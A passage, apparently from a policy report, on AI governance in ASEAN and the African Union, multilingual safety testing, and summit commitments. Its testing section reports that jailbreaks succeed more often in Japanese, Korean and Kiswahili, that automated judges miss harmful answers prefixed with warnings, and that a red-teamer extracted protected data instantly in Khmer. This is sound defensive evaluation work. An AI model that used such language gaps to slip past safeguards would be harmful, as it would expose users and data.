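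DEFA also protects source code, which could affect AI oversight. Similar clauses in other trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign firm's code as a condition of sale, usually with exceptions for regulatory investigations. If DEFA's clause works the same way, a Thai regulator would need such an exception to inspect the code of a Singaporean company's hiring software. American developers might not be protected directly, because these clauses normally cover only firms from the countries that signed.

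Enforcement could be weak even where a duty is clear. ASEAN created a dispute procedure for its economic agreements in 2004, but no member brought a case under it in the following two decades. Governments that settle disputes privately are unlikely to bring their first public complaint over AI training programmes.

### Time to prepare, or time to drift apart

Supporters of soft rules have a good practical case. ERIA counted only six ASEAN members with an explicit AI strategy. A binding law would go mostly unenforced in a country without trained officials, while voluntary guidance lets each government start with the capacity it has. Even the EU, with far more money and staff, had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. ASEAN also decides by consensus, so the alternative to a voluntary guide in 2024 was probably no regional text.

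Southeast Asia still has much to do to prepare for AI. The ASEAN Foundation, with support from Google's charitable arm, studied how ready the region's schools were. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that almost 90 per cent of students in Vietnam used generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training. The foundation's wider programme had trained more than 100,000 people across the region. This training builds capacity, but teaching students to check a chatbot's answers does not prepare regulators to judge a developer's safety tests.

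If the argument about buying time is right and guidance is a step towards firmer rules, later texts should be stricter than earlier ones. They mostly aren't. The main exception is DEFA, whose AI programmes do not exist yet. On 15 November 2026, the day after DEFA was signed, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses that encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks in line with their own laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and plans to make AI adoption by businesses a major priority, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

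Critics argue that members use the time to move towards different outside models. The clearest example is the contrast between Vietnam and Singapore. Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first standalone AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, much as the EU does. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet the rules, and foreign suppliers of those systems need a contact point in Vietnam. The law differs from the EU's by adding a state fund for AI development.

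Singapore has no general AI law. It relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents added in January 2026, and on a testing toolkit called AI Verify. In 2023, Singapore and the United States mapped AI Verify onto the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, so that a company could use one set of tests for both. Singapore does legislate on narrow problems, such as deepfakes of election candidates, which it banned in 2024.

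A small Singaporean company that sells software for screening job applicants can choose whether to run AI Verify in Singapore and publish the results. If Vietnam treats that software as high-risk, the company also has to classify it, prepare a file and show that it complies. The ASEAN Guide doesn't help much, because it does not commit Vietnam to accept a test done in Singapore.

Vietnam would probably have passed its AI law even without the Guide, because it wanted its own AI industry and its own rules. Divergence between countries can also be useful. If Vietnam's checks catch faulty medical software that Singapore's voluntary tests miss, neighbouring countries will learn something they could not have learned under a single regional rule. A government that picks the European approach while its neighbour picks a more American one is arguably using its autonomy.

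Separate national systems weaken the members' collective bargaining power. ASEAN has more than 660 million people, about 200 million more than the EU, although its combined economy is only around a fifth as large. No member except perhaps Indonesia could hope to set terms for a frontier developer alone. As a group, they might at least get incident reports or early access for testers in return for market access. Separate systems make such a demand harder to agree on and let developers deal with each government in turn.

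ASEAN's lack of binding rules has probably made little difference to severe risks from frontier models so far, since even a binding regional treaty could not have made OpenAI halt training in California. It has mattered more for deployers, because members could enforce rules on them now. A modest agreement among members to accept each other's safety tests and share incident reports would let Vietnam keep its law and Singapore its frameworks. Members could make that agreement through ASEAN AI Safe or DEFA.

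Some leaders want to go further. At the Manila summit, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, proposed that ASEAN develop its own AI strategy without having to choose between the superpowers (Thai PBS World, *PM presents Thailand's vision for ASEAN*). The same week, Japan and ASEAN launched a partnership on AI threats (Head Topics, *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*). Malaysia has called for closer work with China (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). A common strategy would need the consent of all eleven governments, including those that already have a preferred partner.

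## Recasting safety as development and control of data: the African Union

Africa already has a common AI strategy of the kind that Thailand's prime minister proposed for ASEAN. Foreign ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024, two months after companies made the Seoul promises. Like ASEAN's Guide, the strategy is voluntary, but it is written mainly for governments that want more AI rather than for organisations that use it. Most of it deals with the dangers that Africans will miss out on AI, that models will misrepresent them, or that outsiders will control their data.

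### Who wrote the strategy

In 2019, African communications ministers asked member states to form a working group on a common AI position. The project moved slowly until November 2023, when ministers approved an outline. The Executive Council, where the foreign ministers meet, then told the African Union Commission, the Union's permanent staff, to speed up. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and completed a full draft in May. Communications ministers endorsed it unanimously in June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024).

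The drafters came from the Union's departments, its working group on AI, Africa's regional economic blocs and UN agencies. UNESCO had a special role. The final text acknowledges its technical support, while the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) had credited it with "Technical and Financial support". The strategy also recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems and one of its online courses for policymakers.

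This is fairly good evidence that the African Union localised a norm, but that norm was UNESCO's Recommendation. The drafters grafted its ethical principles onto Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and onto Ubuntu, an African ethic that puts the community before the individual. Their survey of international texts covers the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and ASEAN's Guide, but not the Seoul commitments. So the African Union wrote about other subjects rather than diluting the companies' promise to halt.

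### What the 110 actions cover

The strategy has fifteen areas of action, from farming to global diplomacy. Each chapter ends with a list of specific actions, 110 in all:

| Subject of the chapter | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Using AI in government, farming, health, education, climate work and business | 34 |
| Data, computing, skills, research and media literacy | 24 |
| Cooperation within Africa and with the rest of the world | 21 |
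| Governance and regulation | 15 |
| Gender equality, inclusion and diversity | 5 |
| Safety and security | 5 |
| Investment | 3 |
| Training for the African Union and its members | 3 |

This count is crude, since creating a regulator and creating a web portal each count as one action. Some of the governance actions would also make AI safer, such as setting up public registers of the AI systems used in member states and the incidents they cause. Still, more than half of the actions are about adopting AI or building the capacity to adopt it, and fewer than one in twenty are in the safety chapter.

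The strategy names ten main risks in four groups. The environmental group covers emissions, water use and electronic waste. The second group covers bias and privacy, and the third covers gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and intellectual property. The last group, "Risks to African Values", covers disinformation, threats to democracy and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The list does not include the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes human control.

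Okolo and Raji point out that these categories differ from the EU's risk tiers. The African Union sorts risks by what they harm, and its categories impose no duties on companies whose systems fall into them.

Control of data is a concern throughout the strategy. The African Union observes that a few companies hold most of the data on Africa's population, and it wants shared regional data pools and common rules for moving data across borders. These plans have a firmer legal basis than anything the Union has written about AI safety. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data came into force in June 2023, nine years after its adoption, and 36 African countries have data protection laws, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). If a chatbot company in Nairobi sold its users' medical questions to an insurer, Kenya's data regulator could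 act without waiting for an AI law.

Data can also be a matter of conventional security. Segun and colleagues recall a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, an accusation the Chinese government denied. That possibility gives officials good reason to ask who controls a system before they ask how capable it is.

### Where severe risks appear

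The safety chapter treats a safe system mainly as one that keeps out unauthorised people and does not leak data. It then lists threats from generative AI to digital life, politics and physical systems such as power grids. The list comes from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, part of a larger British report on frontier AI. That report also warned that AI could help terrorists plan biological or chemical attacks, as CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* notes. The African Union left this warning out. The chapter does add a military danger, in which AI systems on two sides wrongly predict a conflict and each side arms in response to the other.

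The five safety actions are to create an expert group on peace and security, train member states, designate a research centre on AI safety, upgrade national cybersecurity and hold an annual conference. All five are tasks for governments or the Union, so none binds a developer.

In the strategy's governance chapter, the African Union proposes its closest equivalent to the Seoul promise, an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Reviewing systems before they are built is more ambitious than most of what ASEAN has agreed. But the strategy neither requires anyone to apply nor gives the board the power to refuse. OpenAI would therefore have no reason to apply, though a university team in Kigali might do so to gain the Union's support.

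The strategy mentions existential risks once, in its chapter on diplomacy, where it recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about them. Treating these risks as a matter for foreign policy makes sense for a continent without frontier developers. Africa's protection then depends on its influence in those debates, which the strategy describes as limited. Most of the meetings are in rich countries, travel is expensive, and African officials sometimes do not hear about them.

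### From the continental text to national law

Under the strategy, member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for national strategies, governance bodies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects run from 2028 to 2030.

The African Union did not include a budget or staff numbers in the strategy. It plans a regional fund and two financing forums by 2030, and acknowledges that its institutions need more people with the right skills. It wants AI in Africa to rely mainly on African investment so that the continent's capabilities remain sovereign, but it asks foreign partners to support data, computing and training. These partners have far more to spend. Segun and colleagues note that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya alone in 2024.

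National strategies have spread fairly quickly. The African Union counted six stand-alone strategies in July 2024. A year later, Okolo and Raji counted about thirteen, including drafts. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) collected frameworks from thirteen countries by mid-2026, four of which were not on the earlier list. Together the two lists cover at least 17 of the Union's 55 members, just under a third. The strategies and frameworks are mostly plans and soft law.

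On safety, the Union has appointed the promised experts as an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety centre anywhere in Africa in 2025. They also thought that the later declaration of the Global AI Summit on Africa contained little about safety. So far, the Union has produced more advice on safety than capacity to test or regulate AI. This slow progress does not prove bad faith, because the first phase was always meant for preparation.

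### The Nigerian and Kenyan bills

Nigeria and Kenya have gone further towards binding duties. Nigeria's House of Representatives combined four AI bills and passed them at second reading on 3 December 2024. One of them, the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill, would apply to developers and users. Under it, a company in Lagos that built software for scoring loan applicants would have to assess and reduce the software's risks, protect applicants' data and avoid discrimination. The company would be accountable for the consequences and could face penalties.

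Unlike the Seoul commitments, the bill has penalties, but it has no risk levels that could trigger stricter duties. Okolo and Raji also criticise it for lacking technical specifications. A frontier developer might therefore comply by writing a short risk assessment that it designs itself. Nigeria's national strategy is more precise about risk than the bill. Iluobe and Selvan found that it sorts risks into categories and sets out a formal way to assess them.

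The Robotics Society of Kenya published the country's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, which would create a professional body and require licences for AI and robotics. Licensing is potentially the strictest tool in either country's bills, because an authority can block a product before anyone uses it. But critics find the bill's approach narrow and its enforcement weak. For licensing to work, Kenya would also have to be willing to turn away an unlicensed American model that its banks and schools wanted to use.

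Okolo and Raji describe the Nigerian and Kenyan bills as pending, so none of these duties had legal force when they wrote. After a second reading, a Nigerian bill still needs committee scrutiny, a third reading, the Senate's agreement and the president's assent. Until the bills become law, both countries can act against AI companies only through older laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and cybercrime.

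### What African governments talk about

To find out how much attention African governments pay to safety, Iluobe and Selvan gathered 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten countries and the African Union. They also gathered the national frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union's strategy. They read every document in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety. They also rated how detailed the strategies were about institutions and enforcement. They decided against computer analysis because the collection was too small and varied.

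All fourteen strategies scored high for development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high for safety, and six scored low: those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. The safety concerns in the strategies were mostly disinformation, bias, privacy breaches, cybercrime and other risks from today's systems, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. "Structural" risks, such as a few companies gaining excessive power or advanced systems pursuing harmful goals, received little attention.

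Ethiopia's written strategy scored medium-high on safety, but the country's public statements scored low. In 2026, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". This gap suggests that the strategy is a poor guide to what Ethiopia's leaders will fund, but it does not by itself prove decoupling, because speeches and strategies have different audiences.

The study is a useful guide to official priorities, but its safety score is broad. The score combines ethics, governance and risk management, so the African Union's strategy scored medium-high with only five actions in its safety chapter. The sample covers only occasions when AI was the main subject and leaves out some material because of language. Iluobe and Selvan also do not report checking whether other readers would have given the same ratings.

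Their conclusion that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all" is also too strong, because they found that Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms and "data colonialism" (foreign companies' extraction of a country's data). Both fit their own definition of a structural risk. African governments do worry about who controls AI, but they have written much less about what the most capable models might do.

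### A proposal for an African safety agenda

Segun and colleagues propose five measures to fill this gap. Governments would base their AI rules on human rights, with particular protection for the people most exposed to economic harm. Schools and public campaigns would teach people about AI and its risks. A monitoring system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in more than 25 African languages.

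The fourth measure is an African AI Safety Institute. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent and help governments write policy. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, probably its hardest task, since Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. Kenya, the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, had no institute of its own in 2025. Others had already called for an African institute, or for a smaller task force under the African AI Council, a continental coordinating body.

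The plan's final proposal is an annual African Union forum on AI safety for all members, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. Companies would find a request for test results harder to dismiss if it came from 55 governments rather than from Malawi alone. But the governments would first have to agree on what to ask for, and some already have valuable deals with those companies.

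The plan has no budget, but it would build on the annual safety conference and research centre that the Union has already promised in its strategy. Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the plan, also contributed to the strategy.

### Imported priorities or shared risks

Some Africans think it is too early even to discuss AI. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued in 2025 that Africa should not talk about AI while many people lack electricity. His objection applies to AI in general, but a narrower version is a serious argument against spending on frontier safety. If only ten of a government's officials understand AI, having them write rules for catastrophic misuse leaves them less time to check the software that decides who gets a loan. Iluobe and Selvan compare safety, on this view, to a luxury good, which countries buy once they have met their basic needs.

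The best evidence for this side is the scale of Africa's needs. The African Union estimates that existing data centres meet only about 10 per cent of the continent's demand, and power cuts are common in most countries. Jobs are also at stake. An industry association that Segun and colleagues cite says Kenya has almost two million digital workers, and AI could take over much of the customer service and data work that such workers do for foreign firms. Segun and colleagues themselves worry that powerful states' focus on technical safety could push these economic harms off the global agenda.

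The charge that safety is "imported" is weaker. Canadian and British development programmes funded the African safety agenda, but UNESCO also supported the drafting of the African Union's development-centred strategy. Since both received foreign money, the funding does not show which of them reflects African priorities. There is also little sign that frontier safety has displaced anything so far. Five of the strategy's 110 actions are in the safety chapter, and none of them concerns frontier developers.

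Those on the other side point out that frontier models cross borders more easily than safeguards do. A criminal can use an American model to find weaknesses in a Ghanaian ministry's website, and the ministry may have nobody able to respond. Segun and colleagues cite an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and Africa's average score in this area was the lowest of any region. The data end in November 2023, before most of the national strategies, so the situation has probably improved somewhat. Because the index also counts ordinary reliability, it is at best indirect evidence about severe risks.

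African states also have little say over the rules. None of them joined the Seoul Declaration or helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty. Iluobe and Selvan warn that infrastructure, contracts and standards are hard to change once in place, so governments that wait may have fewer choices later. This answers the luxury-good view better than their other argument, that disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans. Those harms justify work on disinformation and surveillance, which many governments have begun, but they do not settle whether to spend anything on catastrophic risks.

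The strongest objection to a large African effort on frontier safety is that Africans may get part of the benefit without it. When a developer trains its model to refuse certain requests to satisfy the EU, the model usually refuses them in Accra too. An African institute would add little by repeating the EU's tests. It would add more by testing what European regulators have no reason to check, and by giving African governments enough expertise to question what developers tell them. Better cybersecurity teams would be useful whether or not Africa needs a large frontier safety effort, because they protect a hospital from criminal gangs as well as from an escaped AI agent.

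The African Union's recasting adds to safety norms only if African governments keep the duties on severe risks and attach their own on data, bias and development. A health ministry in Accra, for example, could agree to buy a model only if the supplier protects patients' records, shows that the model works in Twi, and provides independent test results for severe risks. The recasting replaces those norms if good data protection and local benefits become enough for a government to call a model safe. The ministry would then buy a model that kept every record private without asking whether its developer had set a level of risk at which it would stop. The African Union's strategy includes common standards for buying AI with public money, which would be a natural place to require data protection, performance in local languages and tests for severe risks. The standards' stated aim is "fair, just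 and inclusive" AI, with no mention of severe risks.

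## Testing models in local languages and settings

If a health ministry in Accra asks a supplier for independent safety tests, it will probably receive results from tests in English, although its patients may write to the model in Twi. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests largely with English examples. Training data in other languages usually contains less text and fewer refusals, so a model may understand a harmful question well enough to answer it but fail to decline. Protection can therefore vary with the user's language, which weakens the argument that Africans and Latin Americans benefit automatically when a developer trains its model to satisfy the EU.

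### How to build a regional test

A team in Nairobi that wants to know whether a model is as safe in Kiswahili as in English first has to choose which harms to test for. Local knowledge matters here because a ready-made list from abroad could easily leave out a concern such as caste in India. When Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asked experts from nine Asian countries which kinds of bias concerned them most, India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

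Next, the team writes prompts or translates existing ones. Translation makes it easier to compare results across languages, but an accurate translation can still be a bad test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that did not work as a test of misuse in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

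The team then gives the model the same prompts in both languages, ideally several times because its answers vary. Fluent speakers judge the answers against written criteria. Human judging is slow and expensive, so many testers also use an automated judge, a second language model that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable.

When the team compares the two languages, it has to check that any gap comes from the model and not from the reviewers. In one case, a French reviewer thought an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, while an English reviewer accepted a similar answer. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

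A small average gap between languages can also hide larger gaps on particular tests. French and English results differed by only about one percentage point overall, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting attempts to override their instructions.

### Who belongs to the testing network

Vij and colleagues reported on a joint exercise by an international network of government testing bodies. Governments founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

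*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia, and none are from Latin America or South Asia.

The network mainly develops shared methods. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. Access to unreleased models depends largely on separate agreements with developers. The American institute, for example, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered access to major new models before release. Kenya would probably find such an agreement harder to get because it has no frontier developer and a much smaller market.

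### What the joint exercises found

The network began with a pilot in which members ran one model on two testing platforms and compared their methods, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In the second exercise, which Singapore led in the months before February 2025, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

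A full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Some languages had only part of the set. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results.

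The jailbreaking results were much more worrying. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. Japan's team found that 63.7 per cent of attacks on one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English. For the other model, the rates were 33 and 23 per cent. The jailbreaking set had 251 prompts, so the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though translation flaws may have contributed to it.

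English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 points lower.

Results also varied between the two models, by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry would want to know which one did better, but the published results identify them only as Model A and Model B. Anonymity probably makes it easier for institutes to work together and for developers to cooperate, but it also means that a developer doesn't lose customers over poor results.

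*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested AI agents in nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as an imitation email account, so that mistakes could not hurt anyone. Some tasks involved harmful requests, while others involved innocent but risky ones. For example, if a user asked the agent to send a file to a colleague and the address book had two people with that name, a safe agent would ask which one.

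| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What members tested | Answers to questions | Agents carrying out tasks, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Size of the test | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average safe results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Range across languages | Above 80% for one model and above 60% for the other | About 33–57% and 14–35% |
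| How often an automated judge disagreed with people | More than 5% in six of ten languages, up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other |

The agents did far worse, but a pass rate of 23 per cent does not mean that an agent caused harm in the other 77 per cent of tasks. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, could not use the tools. In English, agents could not carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The exercises also used different models and tasks, so the table cannot show how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots.

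The third exercise is weak evidence about differences between languages. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once. English looked slightly better overall, but only because of one of the two models. Kenya contributed just ten of the fraud tasks, but they are important because a test that only translates foreign tasks will miss fraud that is common in Nairobi and rare elsewhere.

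The network's main exercises covered only a small part of frontier risk. The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity, but neither set of language results covers help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. The two models in the second exercise are also well behind those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may have much better safeguards in Japanese or Kiswahili, but confirming this would require new tests.

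### Whether an automated judge can replace people

Automated judges matter most to governments that cannot pay many reviewers. They recognise acceptable answers reasonably well but are worse at noticing harmful ones, and the overall rate of disagreement can hide this weakness.

The problem is clearest in Japan's results, where reviewers considered 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable but the automated judge flagged only 41 of them. A government relying on the judge would have reported a failure rate of about 10 per cent instead of the reviewers' 20 per cent. For the other model, the judge flagged 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. The judge did not wrongly reject any answers in either set, so its count could serve as a rough minimum for the number of harmful answers.

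In the second exercise, the most common mistake was accepting an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. Disagreement between the reviewers and the judge reached 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Vij and colleagues report that reviewers could see the judge's decision before making their own, so the true rates may have been higher. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the judges' decisions off the main sheet that reviewers used.

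The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the third exercise, which tested agents. Kiswahili had been one of the four languages with disagreement of no more than 5 per cent in the second exercise, which tested chatbot answers, so a judge that works well for chatbots may still be unreliable for agents. Automation therefore saves the least work in the languages where it would be most useful. A small team in Nairobi could use an automated judge to sort thousands of answers, but Kiswahili speakers would still have to check a sizeable sample of those it accepted.

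### Singapore's exercises with its neighbours

IMDA's 2024 exercise used red teaming, in which people deliberately search for a system's weaknesses. Fifty-four experts from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam tested four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. Most of these countries are outside the testing network, so Singapore was again bringing its neighbours into work that a smaller group had begun.

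Participants behaved like ordinary users and submitted 2,209 answers that they considered biased. Trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them, and 86.1 per cent of those had taken only one message to produce. Another 308 people then took part online, and 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions were accepted. This is good evidence that biased answers are easy to find in normal use.

The exercise is weaker evidence on whether models are safer in English. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted cases in the first event, but that is a share of the failures found, not a failure rate. If participants had made 1,000 attempts in English and 3,000 in regional languages, for example, the about 409 English cases would give a failure rate of 41 per cent, and the 926 regional ones a rate of 31 per cent. IMDA warns that the participants' language skills affected the split.

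In 2026, IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, to test whether simulated apps would leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed just over an hour to extract data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, and a participant who tried English first would have learned something about the app before trying Khmer. The full report also concludes that weaknesses are more pronounced in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

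Officials from ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance observed the 2026 exercise. A test like this would suit ASEAN AI Safe, the region's planned safety network, because Cambodia would need Khmer speakers to run the test but not a frontier developer.

Researchers are also building reusable tests. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which is spoken in Singapore, India and Sri Lanka. African languages have much less coverage. Kiswahili was the only one in the joint exercises, and it has far more speakers than most. The ministry in Accra still could not use any of these results to judge a model's safety in Twi.

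### What companies promised in New Delhi

Frontier developers publicly promised multilingual testing at the India AI Impact Summit, where they endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The first seven had also made the Seoul commitments, which no Indian company had joined.

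Under the first commitment, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that India's technology ministry wants the data to inform policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". The data could also guide safety testing. If Kenyans mostly asked a chatbot about health, the team in Nairobi would know to test medical answers first. But the published figures might combine Kenya with the rest of Africa, and outsiders could not check them without the company's records.

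The second commitment is to improve how companies evaluate their systems across languages, cultures and local uses. It differs from the Seoul promise mainly in what a company might have to give up:

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central promise | Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard keeps its risk below the threshold | Publish findings about usage and improve multilingual and local evaluation |
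| What sets off the duty | The model reaches a risk threshold that the company chose | The next summit, for the usage findings |
| Outside check | The company explains what part outsiders play, if any | Companies are expected to report through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima Process |
| Likely cost of compliance | Possibly a whole product | Staff time, testing costs and perhaps some embarrassing results |

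A company could keep the second promise without addressing severe risks. It might test whether its model gives good farming advice in Hindi, which would be useful to Indian farmers but would not show whether the model refuses to help with a weapon. In The Asia Group's account, a bad result does not oblige a company to repair or withhold the model.

The usage findings promised in the first commitment are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so no signatory is late yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of this kind in 2025, so they probably need to do little more than continue. On local evaluation, Anthropic announced work during the summit with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations active in India. The partnerships are a start, but an Indian buyer would need to see the results to know how the model performed.

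### An addition to the safety norm or an easier substitute

Supporters of the New Delhi approach can point to a gap in the Seoul commitments. A company halts under clause IV only if its tests reveal an intolerable risk. If it tests only in English, and the model's safeguards are much weaker in Korean, the company may wrongly judge the remaining risk to be below its threshold. Multilingual evaluation could make the promise to halt stricter without changing its wording.

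The benefit would extend beyond Korean speakers. If a safeguard fails in one language, anyone who can use that language can exploit the failure, wherever they live. The danger is smaller in languages the model handles badly. Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and such answers are unlikely to help a competent criminal. That protection may disappear as models improve, unless their safeguards in those languages improve too.

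Local testing also gives smaller states something to contribute. Kenya cannot match an American developer's computing power, but it has people who can recognize fraud as it is practiced in Nairobi. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the New Delhi requirement for multilingual evaluation the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it, but acknowledges that it is nonbinding. At the same summit, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for trustworthy AI, which could train some of the people needed for this testing.

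Critics can reply that the summits replaced a hard commitment with an easier one. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how their focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. Governments had missed their own deadline to agree on shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit, and the company commitments in New Delhi covered usage and languages instead. Companies could therefore appear cooperative at a summit without discussing what level of risk would make them stop.

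There is little reason to think the New Delhi summit caused Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, although the timing seems to support the critics. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, five days after the companies announced the New Delhi commitments. But a rewrite of that size would have taken much longer than five days, and Anthropic gave other reasons for it. The summit and the rewrite may have reflected the same political mood.

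The New Delhi commitments also did not cancel the Seoul ones, so the seven companies that endorsed both still have both sets of promises to keep. It is unclear whether a tougher agenda would have produced thresholds. The summit's separate declaration had the support of 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, partly because its demands were so modest. Some of them would probably not have supported it if it had included a demand to halt dangerous models.

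The critics are right about the summits' agenda, but the tests are still valuable, as their supporters say. A company could satisfy both groups by reporting in Geneva its severe-risk results for each language and the threshold it applied to each. But it could keep the first New Delhi promise by reporting only how many people use its chatbot.

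## What gives the leading AI powers influence over regional rules

A government that wants safety test results from an American or Chinese developer usually wants other things from the United States or China too, such as chips, lower tariffs, loans or early warning of an attack. Sometimes an official or a treaty openly ties one of these to a country's rules, which leaves a public record of the pressure. More often, a ministry that depends on a foreign supplier drops a clause from its AI bill without being threatened, and it is easy to mistake that decision for a response to pressure.

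### Chips and cloud services

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train and run large AI models, so the US government can use export licences to decide who gets them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Most others, including Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, each had a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027.

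A government in the middle tier could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. Each government would have bargained for itself, making a common regional position harder to hold. The rule divided even the EU, putting ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, and the European Commission objected publicly.

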